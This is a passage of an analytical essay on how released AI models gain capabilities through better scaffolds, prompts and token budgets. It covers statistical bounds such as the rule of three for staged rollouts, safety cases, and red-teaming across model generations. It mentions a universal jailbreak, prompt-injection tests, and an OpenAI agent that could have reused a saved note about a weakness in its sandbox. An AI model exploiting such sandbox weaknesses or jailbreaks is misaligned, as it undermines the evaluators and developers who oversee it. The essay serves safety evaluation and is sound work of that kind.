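| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 scores are ARC Prize's verified results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The better GPT-6.2 Astra run also cost less, at $4,100 compared with $24,200 on the standard setup. With GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning switched off.

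GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a gain after release. It had already been released, with an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, when OpenAI retested it with two API settings, one that retained reasoning and one that condensed old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup had discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

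The scoring rule exaggerates these differences somewhat. For each level, it divides the number of actions a skilled human beginner needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If GPT-6.2 Astra had been equally efficient on every level, a score of 70.3% would mean that it used about 19% more actions than the human. On the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3.6 times the human number to 1.6 times. These estimates are rough because the models probably failed some levels.

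François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but, with good reason, rejects software built for the benchmark. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't know.

That is a serious weakness in a test of general intelligence, but it would not matter to an intruder who has one target and can build a scaffold for it. Building one would still take skill and close knowledge of the target, which rules out most people. A dangerous-capability test should probably measure what a capable attacker could build in a few weeks.

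### How far evaluators underestimate models

Testers can easily cut back on computing time. The UK's AI Security Institute ran frontier models with large computing budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields, and found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones.

AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains six points per doubling. With 40 million tokens, which is four doublings, it would succeed 54% of the time. AISI had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and the rates must level off somewhere below 100%.

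AISI caps some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the cap, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. A cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do for someone who uses more tokens.

Better software can also help with physical tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with new ones, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The new controls let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. The researchers developed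 them with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the reduction in time is unlikely to be due to chance.

Academic research is a weak check on this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those whose models could be scored, the median paper tested a model that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the capability gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag was growing. The lag was only about a third as large among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, so estimated dates may account for part of the overall figure.

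The reporting of settings was worse, with only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosing whether reasoning was switched on. More than half of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would recur in a better test.

### Why a test at release gives a lower bound

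A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses lying as an example. A model that lies in one of a hundred tests can lie, but if it lies in none, the only certain conclusion is that it didn't lie in those hundred situations.

People discover what AI models can do largely by trial and error, so some capabilities are found only after release. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, call this the capability elicitation problem. If discovery depends mostly on the amount of effort, it is hard to say when testers have done enough, and a small team may give false assurance by missing capabilities that the public later finds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that "you have to deploy [a model] to a million people" to discover some of its abilities.

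The more people use a system, the more likely it is that at least one of them will discover a dangerous capability. If each user has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a way to bring it out, the chance that at least one does is 0.02% with 20 users, 1% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with a million. An expert tester would have a far better chance than an ordinary user, but there are few expert testers, and they have to stop at some point.

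Once one person finds and shares a way to get a new capability out of a released model, others can use it too. AutoGPT, a scaffold that had GPT-4 write and carry out its own list of subtasks, was the most popular project on GitHub in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. Its users didn't have to know how to build an agent. The potential for misuse therefore depends on the best method in circulation, which may get far more out of the model than most people do.

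Each wider release in a staged rollout gives the developer more information about what the model can do and also increases what it can do in practice. Test results from an earlier stage are still valid as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities, but they become less useful.

### How later elicitation uses up a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available techniques and leaving a safety margin for techniques developed later. Anthropic's 2023 policy left such a margin by counting a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treating the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

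One can also express a margin in training compute. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at the level a developer's current model would reach with 20 times its training compute. The developer tests the model as well as it can, finds it far below that level, and releases it. The gains in this example are invented, and each is smaller than most in the survey.

| Event | Gain | Total gain since release | Margin left |
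|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None | 1 | 20 |
| Users discover a better prompt | 3 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Someone publishes a scaffold with new tools | 4 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Prices fall, so users make many attempts and keep the best | 2 | 24 | None |

The change that finally makes the system dangerous is the smallest of the three and involves no new idea. Anyone who assessed each change separately would probably have approved it.

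Multiplying the gains is the pessimistic assumption. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques for the same task have diminishing returns. If the second and third gains shrink to their square roots (2 and 1.4), the total is about 8.5, and a margin of 2.4 remains. The gains must also apply to the dangerous task. For example, a calculator improves arithmetic but doesn't help someone grow a virus.

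### What a developer can do afterwards

A developer needs a smaller safety margin if it can notice problems and respond to them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes the options for a model that customers use through the developer's servers. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people may call the model, forbid certain uses, shut the model down, or remove features such as fine-tuning, access to tools, and the ability to work through long documents.

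In one hypothetical case, after a long period of safe use, a company makes a seemingly harmless improvement to its service by raising the number of prompts customers can send per hour. People had already built agents on the model, but these kept hitting the old limit and stopping after a few minutes. With the higher limit, the agents work, and startups sell them to the public. Journalists then discover that someone is using the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and another group of agents turns out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips.

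The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then lifts it some months later after adding other safeguards. The limit had unintentionally been holding back a latent capability. The company learned of the problem from the press rather than discovering it itself.

Retraining is slower and less certain. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them, so a new prompt might bring them out again.

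Withdrawing a model is the surest remedy, but it does more harm the more customers rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies use could itself cause deaths, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks in advance and sign contracts that let them restrict access.

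None of these measures takes back what the model has already produced. That includes stolen data and working attack code, and it can include other models trained on its outputs, which would still work if the original were shut down. For example, researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model Orca on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

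O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Every measure on their list controls access to the developer's servers, which someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need. The developer can delete its own copy or change the licence, but it has no access to the other copies and doesn't know who holds them. The holders can also train away the safeguards, for as little as $200, according to CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*.

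Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's published weights can run it with better scaffolds developed later. The model may still matter less over time, as newer models overtake it and people fix the flaws it could exploit. Publishing weights also has advantages, since outside researchers can examine the model directly and nobody can take it away from people who use it well.

A developer that can restrict access after release needs a much smaller safety margin than one that publishes the weights. If new methods multiplied a model's effective training compute by 4 every year, a developer that could notice a problem and restrict access within three months would need a margin of about 1.4, the fourth root of 4. A developer that published the weights would need a margin that covered every later year too, which would be about 1,000 after five years. Nobody has measured such a steady rate, and the gains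 may well level off. Davidson and colleagues left open whether there is a ceiling, and a developer that publishes weights is betting that one exists below the level of danger.

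## What a period of safe use shows, and how large the next step can be

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can open it to a small group, wait, and open it further if nothing goes wrong. The period without problems is then a sample of how the model behaves in use. If the next group uses the model in much the same way, the sample sets an upper limit on how much trouble could still occur, though that limit is often surprisingly high.

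### The rule of three

Suppose people use a model n times without an incident, such as somebody getting working attack code from it. Let p be the chance of an incident in any one use. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies:

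(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without an incident, the incident rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). After 100,000 such uses, for example, it is below about 3 in 100,000.

Suppose the next stage is k times as large, with k · n uses. At the highest rate consistent with the record, the expected number of incidents is k · n · 3/n = 3k. A longer trial lowers that rate, but the n cancels out, so the expected number depends only on k. A developer that goes from 100,000 uses to 10 million has k = 100 and could face about 300 incidents, the same number as one that goes from 1,000 uses to 100,000.

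The true number may well be zero, since 3k is only the highest number the record can't rule out. But a developer that wanted to keep the worst-case chance of any incident below 5% would need 3k to be about 0.05. The next stage could then be only about a sixtieth the size of the last one, too small to count as a wider release.

People also miss incidents. If they notice only a share d of them, noticed incidents occur at a rate of d · p. The clean record shows that d · p is below 3/n, so p is below 3/(d · n), and the ceiling for the next stage rises to 3k/d.

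| Size of next stage | All incidents noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 times as large | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 100 times as large | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |

A clean record gives no information about d, because it looks the same whether there were no incidents or nobody could detect them. The developer has to estimate d separately, for example by planting fake incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. The estimate should also allow for delays in detection. If somebody steals data with a model's help in the last week of a trial, the theft may go undetected for months, so a developer that expands at the end of that week has very little evidence about what happened during it.

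### When the uses aren't a fair sample

The rule assumes that uses are independent, which is rarely quite true. If the 100,000 uses came from 1,000 people with 100 uses each, and incidents depend almost entirely on who the user is, the developer has in effect sampled only 1,000 people. With a hundred times as many users, the rule still allows for about 300 dangerous ones, but each could cause an incident in all 100 of their uses, for a total of 30,000 incidents.

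The calculation also applies only if the model and the kind of use stay the same between stages. An average rate is misleading if some new users are looking for a dangerous capability.

The result also depends on what counts as an incident. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a model's failures in deployment by multiplying its measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It used three definitions of failure. The narrowest included only harmful answers, the next added failures to refuse, and the widest added gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Over 10 million queries, those rates would mean about 610,000 failures for GPT-OSS and 1.4 million for Gemma, few of which would resemble the incidents people worry about most.

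One crude remedy for all these problems is a safety factor, as when engineers design a bridge to carry several times its expected load. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and multiplying them by such a factor. This seems sensible, though nobody has much basis for choosing the number. The same paper found that 94% of benchmarks include an acknowledgment of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

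### Clean results in tests

The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses it for evaluations the size of AdvBench, a safety benchmark of 520 prompts, and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) for the underlying bound. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful answers below about 0.6%.

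Kaur also asks how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely. After 520 clean answers, the chance that the higher rate is true falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers that chance only to about 43%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean answers can't halve its odds. A moderately sized test therefore provides good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

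Ordinary use can supply far more trials than any test. With 10 million independent uses, Kaur's limit would fall to about 1.4 in 10 million. But people rarely check the answers they get in daily use, whereas every benchmark answer is scored, so a low d can cancel much of the gain.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, studied repeated answers to a single prompt. In one example, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). A sample with no harmful answers can't show that the true rate is above zero, so they also searched for harmful answers by steering the model's internal activity toward them. They then added up the probabilities that the unsteered model gave to the answers they found. The total is a proven minimum for the rate of harmful answers,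 and it can be above zero even when ordinary sampling finds none.

Long tasks complicate the arithmetic because an agent may get several chances at each part. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start an agent at each milestone ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. The researchers ask how many attempts one could allow in deployment while keeping the chance that the agent completes the whole task below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

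If the success rate at each milestone were 8.8%, the agent would still fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so the record can't rule that rate out. What follows depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure:

- If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of this from any given start is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. The record supports up to 169 attempts.
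- If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the record supports just 10 attempts.

While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it for an agent that starts over each time, but multiplies it by about 16 for one that keeps its progress. This matters for agents with memory, such as the OpenAI model that could have used a saved note about a weakness in its sandbox. Giving an agent a way to save notes could make a comfortable safety margin inadequate, even if the agent performs no better on a single attempt.

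The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at each milestone is no higher in deployment than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't check this assumption. It could be false if, for example, people find better scaffolds and prompts after release.

### Building confidence from past operation

Aviation has faced a similar problem for decades. An aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, but Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights by the time *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* was published in 2014. Test flights therefore can't show that a type will be safe for its whole working life. The paper instead suggests requiring enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then using those six months as evidence for the next six, when the fleet is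 larger.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a formal method for self-driving vehicles. They start with the probability, P, that the system has no fault that could ever cause an accident. If it does have one, each trip has some unknown chance q of an accident. After n safe trips, the probability of k · n more safe trips is:

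R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((k+1)n)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Since q is unknown, the method uses the value that makes R lowest. That value is intermediate, because a very faulty system would probably have crashed already and a slightly faulty one will probably continue without crashing. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst case is a fault that had about a 30% chance of causing a crash in the first n trips, and R is 0.94.

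The table shows how confident one must be at the outset to reach 95% confidence that the next stage will be free of accidents.

| Next stage, compared with past safe operation | Initial confidence needed (P) |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as large | 50% |
| The same size | 82% |
| 5 times as large | 92% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

As in the rule of three, only the relative size of the stages matters. Initial confidence makes larger steps possible, and a hundredfold step depends almost entirely on it. Someone who needs to be 95% sure that the next 10 million uses will be safe, after seeing 100,000 safe uses, must have been about 95% sure before the trial began.

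Initial confidence that a system is safe can also shorten a trial. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. For someone already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than those drivers, 69 million miles without a death would be enough.

A record of safe use supports a shorter period of future use when the fleet is growing. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five industrial vehicles run safely for two years, and P is 0.92. If the fleet stayed at five, that record would support another ten years. If ten new vehicles start work every month, it supports only about ten months. If the fleet instead grows by three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the supported period never falls below 15.4 months. The period gets longer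 again as the larger fleet builds up its own record.

The method suits a self-driving crane in a factory better than a language model. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be very confident that a complex machine-learning system has no dangerous faults, so for such systems they propose starting instead from the probability that the accident rate is below some very small bound. This works for an early period, but it can't show that the system is any safer than the bound. They also assume that neither the system nor its use changes. A single accident removes all the confidence built up so far.

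A later paper, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), allows for some change in operating conditions. In it, a vehicle moves to conditions where hazards are less common and completes 200 scenarios there without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. More of the old evidence hardly raises it further, because the maximum depends on the initial beliefs about the system and the change.

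### Letting results set the size of each stage

Software companies often release an update to a small share of users and widen access if their measurements look good. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage. The company first sets a budget for the total harm it will accept and a limit on the risk of ruin, which is the chance of exceeding that budget. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

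1. Compare users who have the update with users who don't, and estimate the update's average effect and how much the effect varies.
2. Work out how much of the budget the release has probably used so far.
3. Give the update to as many new users as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding the remaining budget below the limit for this stage. Never include more than half of the users, so that a comparison group remains.
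4. Give it to nobody if even a small group would be too risky.

The risk limits for the individual stages combine to give the overall limit, so if a company accepts a 5% risk of ruin over ten equally risky stages, it can accept about 0.5% at each stage. Good early results lead to larger stages, and bad ones slow or stop the release.

In simulations with ten stages of 500 users and a 5% limit on the risk of ruin, the actual risk was about 1.2%. This held for several patterns of outcomes, including one with unusually frequent extreme values. The algorithm failed when the update became steadily more harmful, because it chose each stage's size from earlier results, which understated the current harm. Li and colleagues also found that saving some of the budget for later could speed up a release whose effects began badly and then improved.

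This approach would work well for a fault like excessive flattery, which affects many conversations and shows up in averages. It works much less well for rare, severe misuse. If one user in 100,000 can do enormous damage, the first few hundred users will probably include nobody like that, and the algorithm's data will show a harmless average and little variation.

The comparison also works only if giving one user the update doesn't affect anyone else, which isn't true for most dangerous capabilities. If someone uses the updated model to break into a hospital's network, the victims may be in the comparison group or may not use the model at all, so the comparison could miss the harm entirely.

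### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Two economic models reach nearly opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, each sector that has adopted it has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

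Let μ be the probability that a disaster will eventually happen, given that none has happened yet. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ. As time passes without one, μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

For example, if μ starts at 20% and λ is 10% a year, μ falls to 8.4% after ten years and 3.3% after twenty. A sector should switch when:

yearly gain from switching > μ · λ · η · L

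L is the loss to society, over all later years, if the sector is stuck with the new technology after a disaster. If η is 50%, the yearly gain must exceed 1% of L to justify switching at the start, 0.42% after ten years and 0.16% after twenty. Sectors where the technology could do little damage should therefore switch first. Under fairly weak conditions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely.

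A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. Its misuse becomes more harmful as it improves, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits that would come later. Private companies would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If such taxes aren't possible, regulators could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

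Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only by using AI. In this model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, society finds out with probability x, so wider early use makes it more likely that society learns of the harm in time to stop.

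The results depend heavily on whether society can reverse adoption. The table shows the best first step when b is 1, d is 4, and benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as benefits now. (These figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because two formulas printed in the 2024 version don't follow from them.)

| Initial chance that AI is harmful | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
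|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| 20% | Full adoption | 69% |
| 25% | Full adoption | 50% |
| 30% | Full adoption | None |
| 40% | None | None |

At 30%, the expected damage from using AI for a single period is 1.2, which exceeds the benefit of 1. Full adoption is still the best choice if society can reverse it, since the knowledge gained is worth more than the expected loss. If society can't reverse it, that knowledge comes too late to be of much use.

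The two models disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from. In Gans's model, if nothing goes wrong in the first period, the probability of harm falls from μ to:

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Gans expresses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in the same formula by replacing x with a constant λ. People then learn at the same speed however widely they adopt AI, which Gans calls "lab learning". Waiting therefore gives society information without risk in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but no information in Gans's.

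Red teams and academic researchers discover a good deal about AI systems without mass use, which supports some delay in wide release. But the flattery in GPT-4o became obvious only once the whole user base had the update.

Gans's assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to use also seems too simple. By the rule of three, if a fault affects one use in 10,000, 30,000 uses have a 95% chance of revealing it, provided people notice it. Going straight to 10 million uses would add almost nothing to what the developer learns about this fault, but would expose people to about 1,000 incidents. A fault that affects one use in 10 million would probably not appear in any small trial. Small early stages are therefore good for finding common problems, and Gans's case for fast adoption is stronger for rare problems that people could still reverse.

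### When a single incident is too many

For some capabilities, even a single incident, such as the release of a dangerous virus, could be irreversible. Suppose that a developer wants at most a 1% chance of such an incident in the next 10 million uses. The rate would have to be below one in a billion, and showing this with the rule of three would take 3 billion uses without an incident, 300 times as many as the planned stage. A smaller stage can't provide that many uses, so the developer needs another kind of evidence.

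One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research at an AI developer. It starts from a limit on how often the system makes errors and cautiously assumes that each error is as harmful as possible. It then argues that the system can't take enough bad actions in one round of work to sabotage the research, because continued training keeps its error rate low. This reasoning works when serious harm takes many bad actions, but a low error rate is much less reassuring when a single bad action could cause it.

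Safety cases can also be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method, Assurance 2.0, to advanced AI and warns that some doubt will nearly always remain. A calculation by Strigini (2025) shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an argument puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then:

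90% × 1/10,000,000 + 10% × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the main argument is wrong. Strengthening that argument to support an estimate of, say, 1 in a billion would hardly change the total. A second argument that still holds if the first one fails would help much more. If it limited the risk in that case to 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would drop to about 1 in 100,000.

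A short period of safe use can also reduce this doubt. If the argument were wrong and the risk were 1 in 100, there would be only about a 5% chance of completing 300 missions without an accident. After 300 safe missions, the chance that the argument is wrong would fall from 10% to about 0.5%, and the overall risk to about 1 in 20,000. But if a wrong argument meant a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same 300 missions would lower the doubt only from 10% to 9.7%. A small first stage can therefore quickly expose a safety case that is badly wrong, but it can hardly test one that is wrong only about very rare events.

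## Whether small steps make deliberate search for dangerous capabilities easier

Red teams can search for a rare capability instead of waiting for it to show up in use. But they are looking for the worst thing a model can do, and there are too many situations to try them all. An agent that makes 20 choices in a row, with three options each time, has about 3.5 billion possible paths. Checking one path per second would take about 110 years, and a 21st choice would triple that.

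In practice, a red team samples, guesses and follows up on whatever looks promising. Small steps make this easier if most of what the team learned about the last model still holds for the next one.

Red teams look for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model without safeguards could break into a well-defended network. They also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards meant to stop people from using a capability. AISI tested GPT-5.5 for both. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed at the time. But AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole range of forbidden requests. A jailbreak gives an attacker access only to what the model can already do, so this one would not have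 been enough to attack that control system.

### What a red team can carry over from the last model

Developers can start a new search from earlier findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on Astra to check that it had fixed them. Developers can also turn incidents into tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

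Scaffolds also carry over from one model to the next, which may save the most effort in the search for capabilities. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, which raised its score on cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model could then reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it needed with an ordinary scaffold.

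AISI also compared model generations on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. The newest models with a minimal scaffold had historically scored below the previous generation's best model with the best available scaffold. A tester who started from scratch with each release could therefore conclude that the new model was weaker than the old one.

Earlier models can also do some of the searching. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find weaknesses and to train new models to resist them. Searching with an earlier model works best when it is nearly as capable as the new one, because a much weaker attacker may miss situations in which the new model is dangerous.

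Changing less at once also makes it easier to work out what went wrong. Suppose a new model has different training data, a larger memory and access to more tools, and it starts probing other companies' servers. Any of these changes could be responsible, or all of them together. If only the memory is new, the red team can start by investigating that.

Small steps should also make a red team's mistakes less harmful, since a capability it overlooks will be only slightly beyond what the last model could do. This argument is good where abilities grow smoothly but weaker for long tasks, where a slight gain in reliability can let an agent finish an attack it could never finish before.

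### What each step adds to the work

Each new model needs its own search, and the time for it can be short. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and the one for Astra 56 days later, on September 3. By the end of September, OpenAI had added appendices on two smaller GPT-6 models and on Dots, a set of always-on agents. Dots runs on Astra rather than a new model, but always-on agents get into situations that chatbots don't.

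Evaluators also have more to search at each step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

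Longer tasks cost more to test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or slightly more slowly. If tasks keep getting longer at the February rate, they will be about six times longer in a year, and one attempt at the longest will need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens. Falling token prices may well offset the added cost, but only if testers keep raising their token budgets.

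Testers who keep the old token budget miss much of what models can do. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and a few tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

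Known tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Capability tests have the same problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but only 39% on a version covering June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer version may be harder, or some of the older material may have been in Astra's training data. Either way, the original test can't show whether the next model is better than Astra.

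### A toy model of the search

A simple calculation shows when small steps save work. It is only an illustration, since nobody can count the situations a model might meet.

Suppose the final system can meet N different situations. If a developer gets there in one large jump, the red team has to search all N. If the developer instead takes K small steps, each of which changes the model's behavior in a share f of the situations, and the red team can tell which ones changed, it searches f · N situations at each step, or K · f · N in total. If it can't tell, it has to search all N at each step, or K · N in total.

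With a million situations and ten steps, the totals are as follows. The single jump would require a million searches.

| Share changed by each step (f) | Red team can tell what changed | Red team can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | 10 million |
| 5% | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 10% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 30% | 3 million | 10 million |

Searching for dangerous capabilities after each of K small steps takes less work than searching once after a single large jump only if K · f is less than 1, where f is the fraction of a full search that each step requires. Splitting the same change into more steps helps only if each step changes the system correspondingly less. If the red team can't tell what changed, it has to repeat the full search at every step, so ten steps take ten times the work of one jump.

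The calculation assumes that the number of situations stays the same. Suppose instead that new tools and longer tasks double it at every step, until it reaches N at the end. Searching everything at every step then takes only about 2N in total, because the early steps have much less to search. Knowing exactly what changed reduces this to about (1 + f) · N, still slightly more than the N needed after a single jump. So when the number of situations grows this way, small steps don't save any searching, but they at most double it.

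A developer might be willing to do twice as much searching, because a red team that searches after every step can find a dangerous capability at the third step, when the developer can still stop. With a single jump, all the searching happens at the end. The toy model also treats every situation as equally likely to reveal a dangerous capability. Real red teams start with the most likely ones, and experience with earlier models should make them better at choosing.

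### How well developers can tell what changed

OpenAI can compare a new model with the last one fairly directly by having it reply to the same conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allowed this, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. Software then checked the replies for forbidden content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports only two statistically significant changes. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

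To check the method, OpenAI also used it to simulate GPT-5.5, whose real replies it already had. The simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones, with larger errors for rarer problems. This is close for behaviour that occurs a few times in 10,000 replies. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the procedure too much.

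Replaying old conversations shows how a new model handles what people asked the old one. People who found GPT-5.5 useless for some dangerous project probably stopped asking it, so the sample will contain few such requests. The method is therefore good at finding changes in common behaviour but poor at finding new capabilities, which are what a red team most needs to find.

Other evidence suggests that changes are widespread and hard to predict. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, despite being better overall. Doing worse at a task isn't dangerous in itself, and a set of tasks is not the same as a set of situations. But if f were near that range, small steps would stop saving work after roughly three to ten of them. The range also leaves out tasks on which the newer models improved.

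Outside testers also may not get access to every model. In a September 2026 letter, AISI said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October it was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A tester who misses one model has to compare the next one with the model before the gap, which turns two small steps into a larger one.

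### Forecasting the worst response from a small test

A developer who widens access to a model needs to know what will happen with many more requests. The rule of three gives only an upper limit, because it treats every request as a simple success or failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of the same requests. A request that fails once might succeed one time in 10,000 if somebody kept repeating it. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a large deployment:

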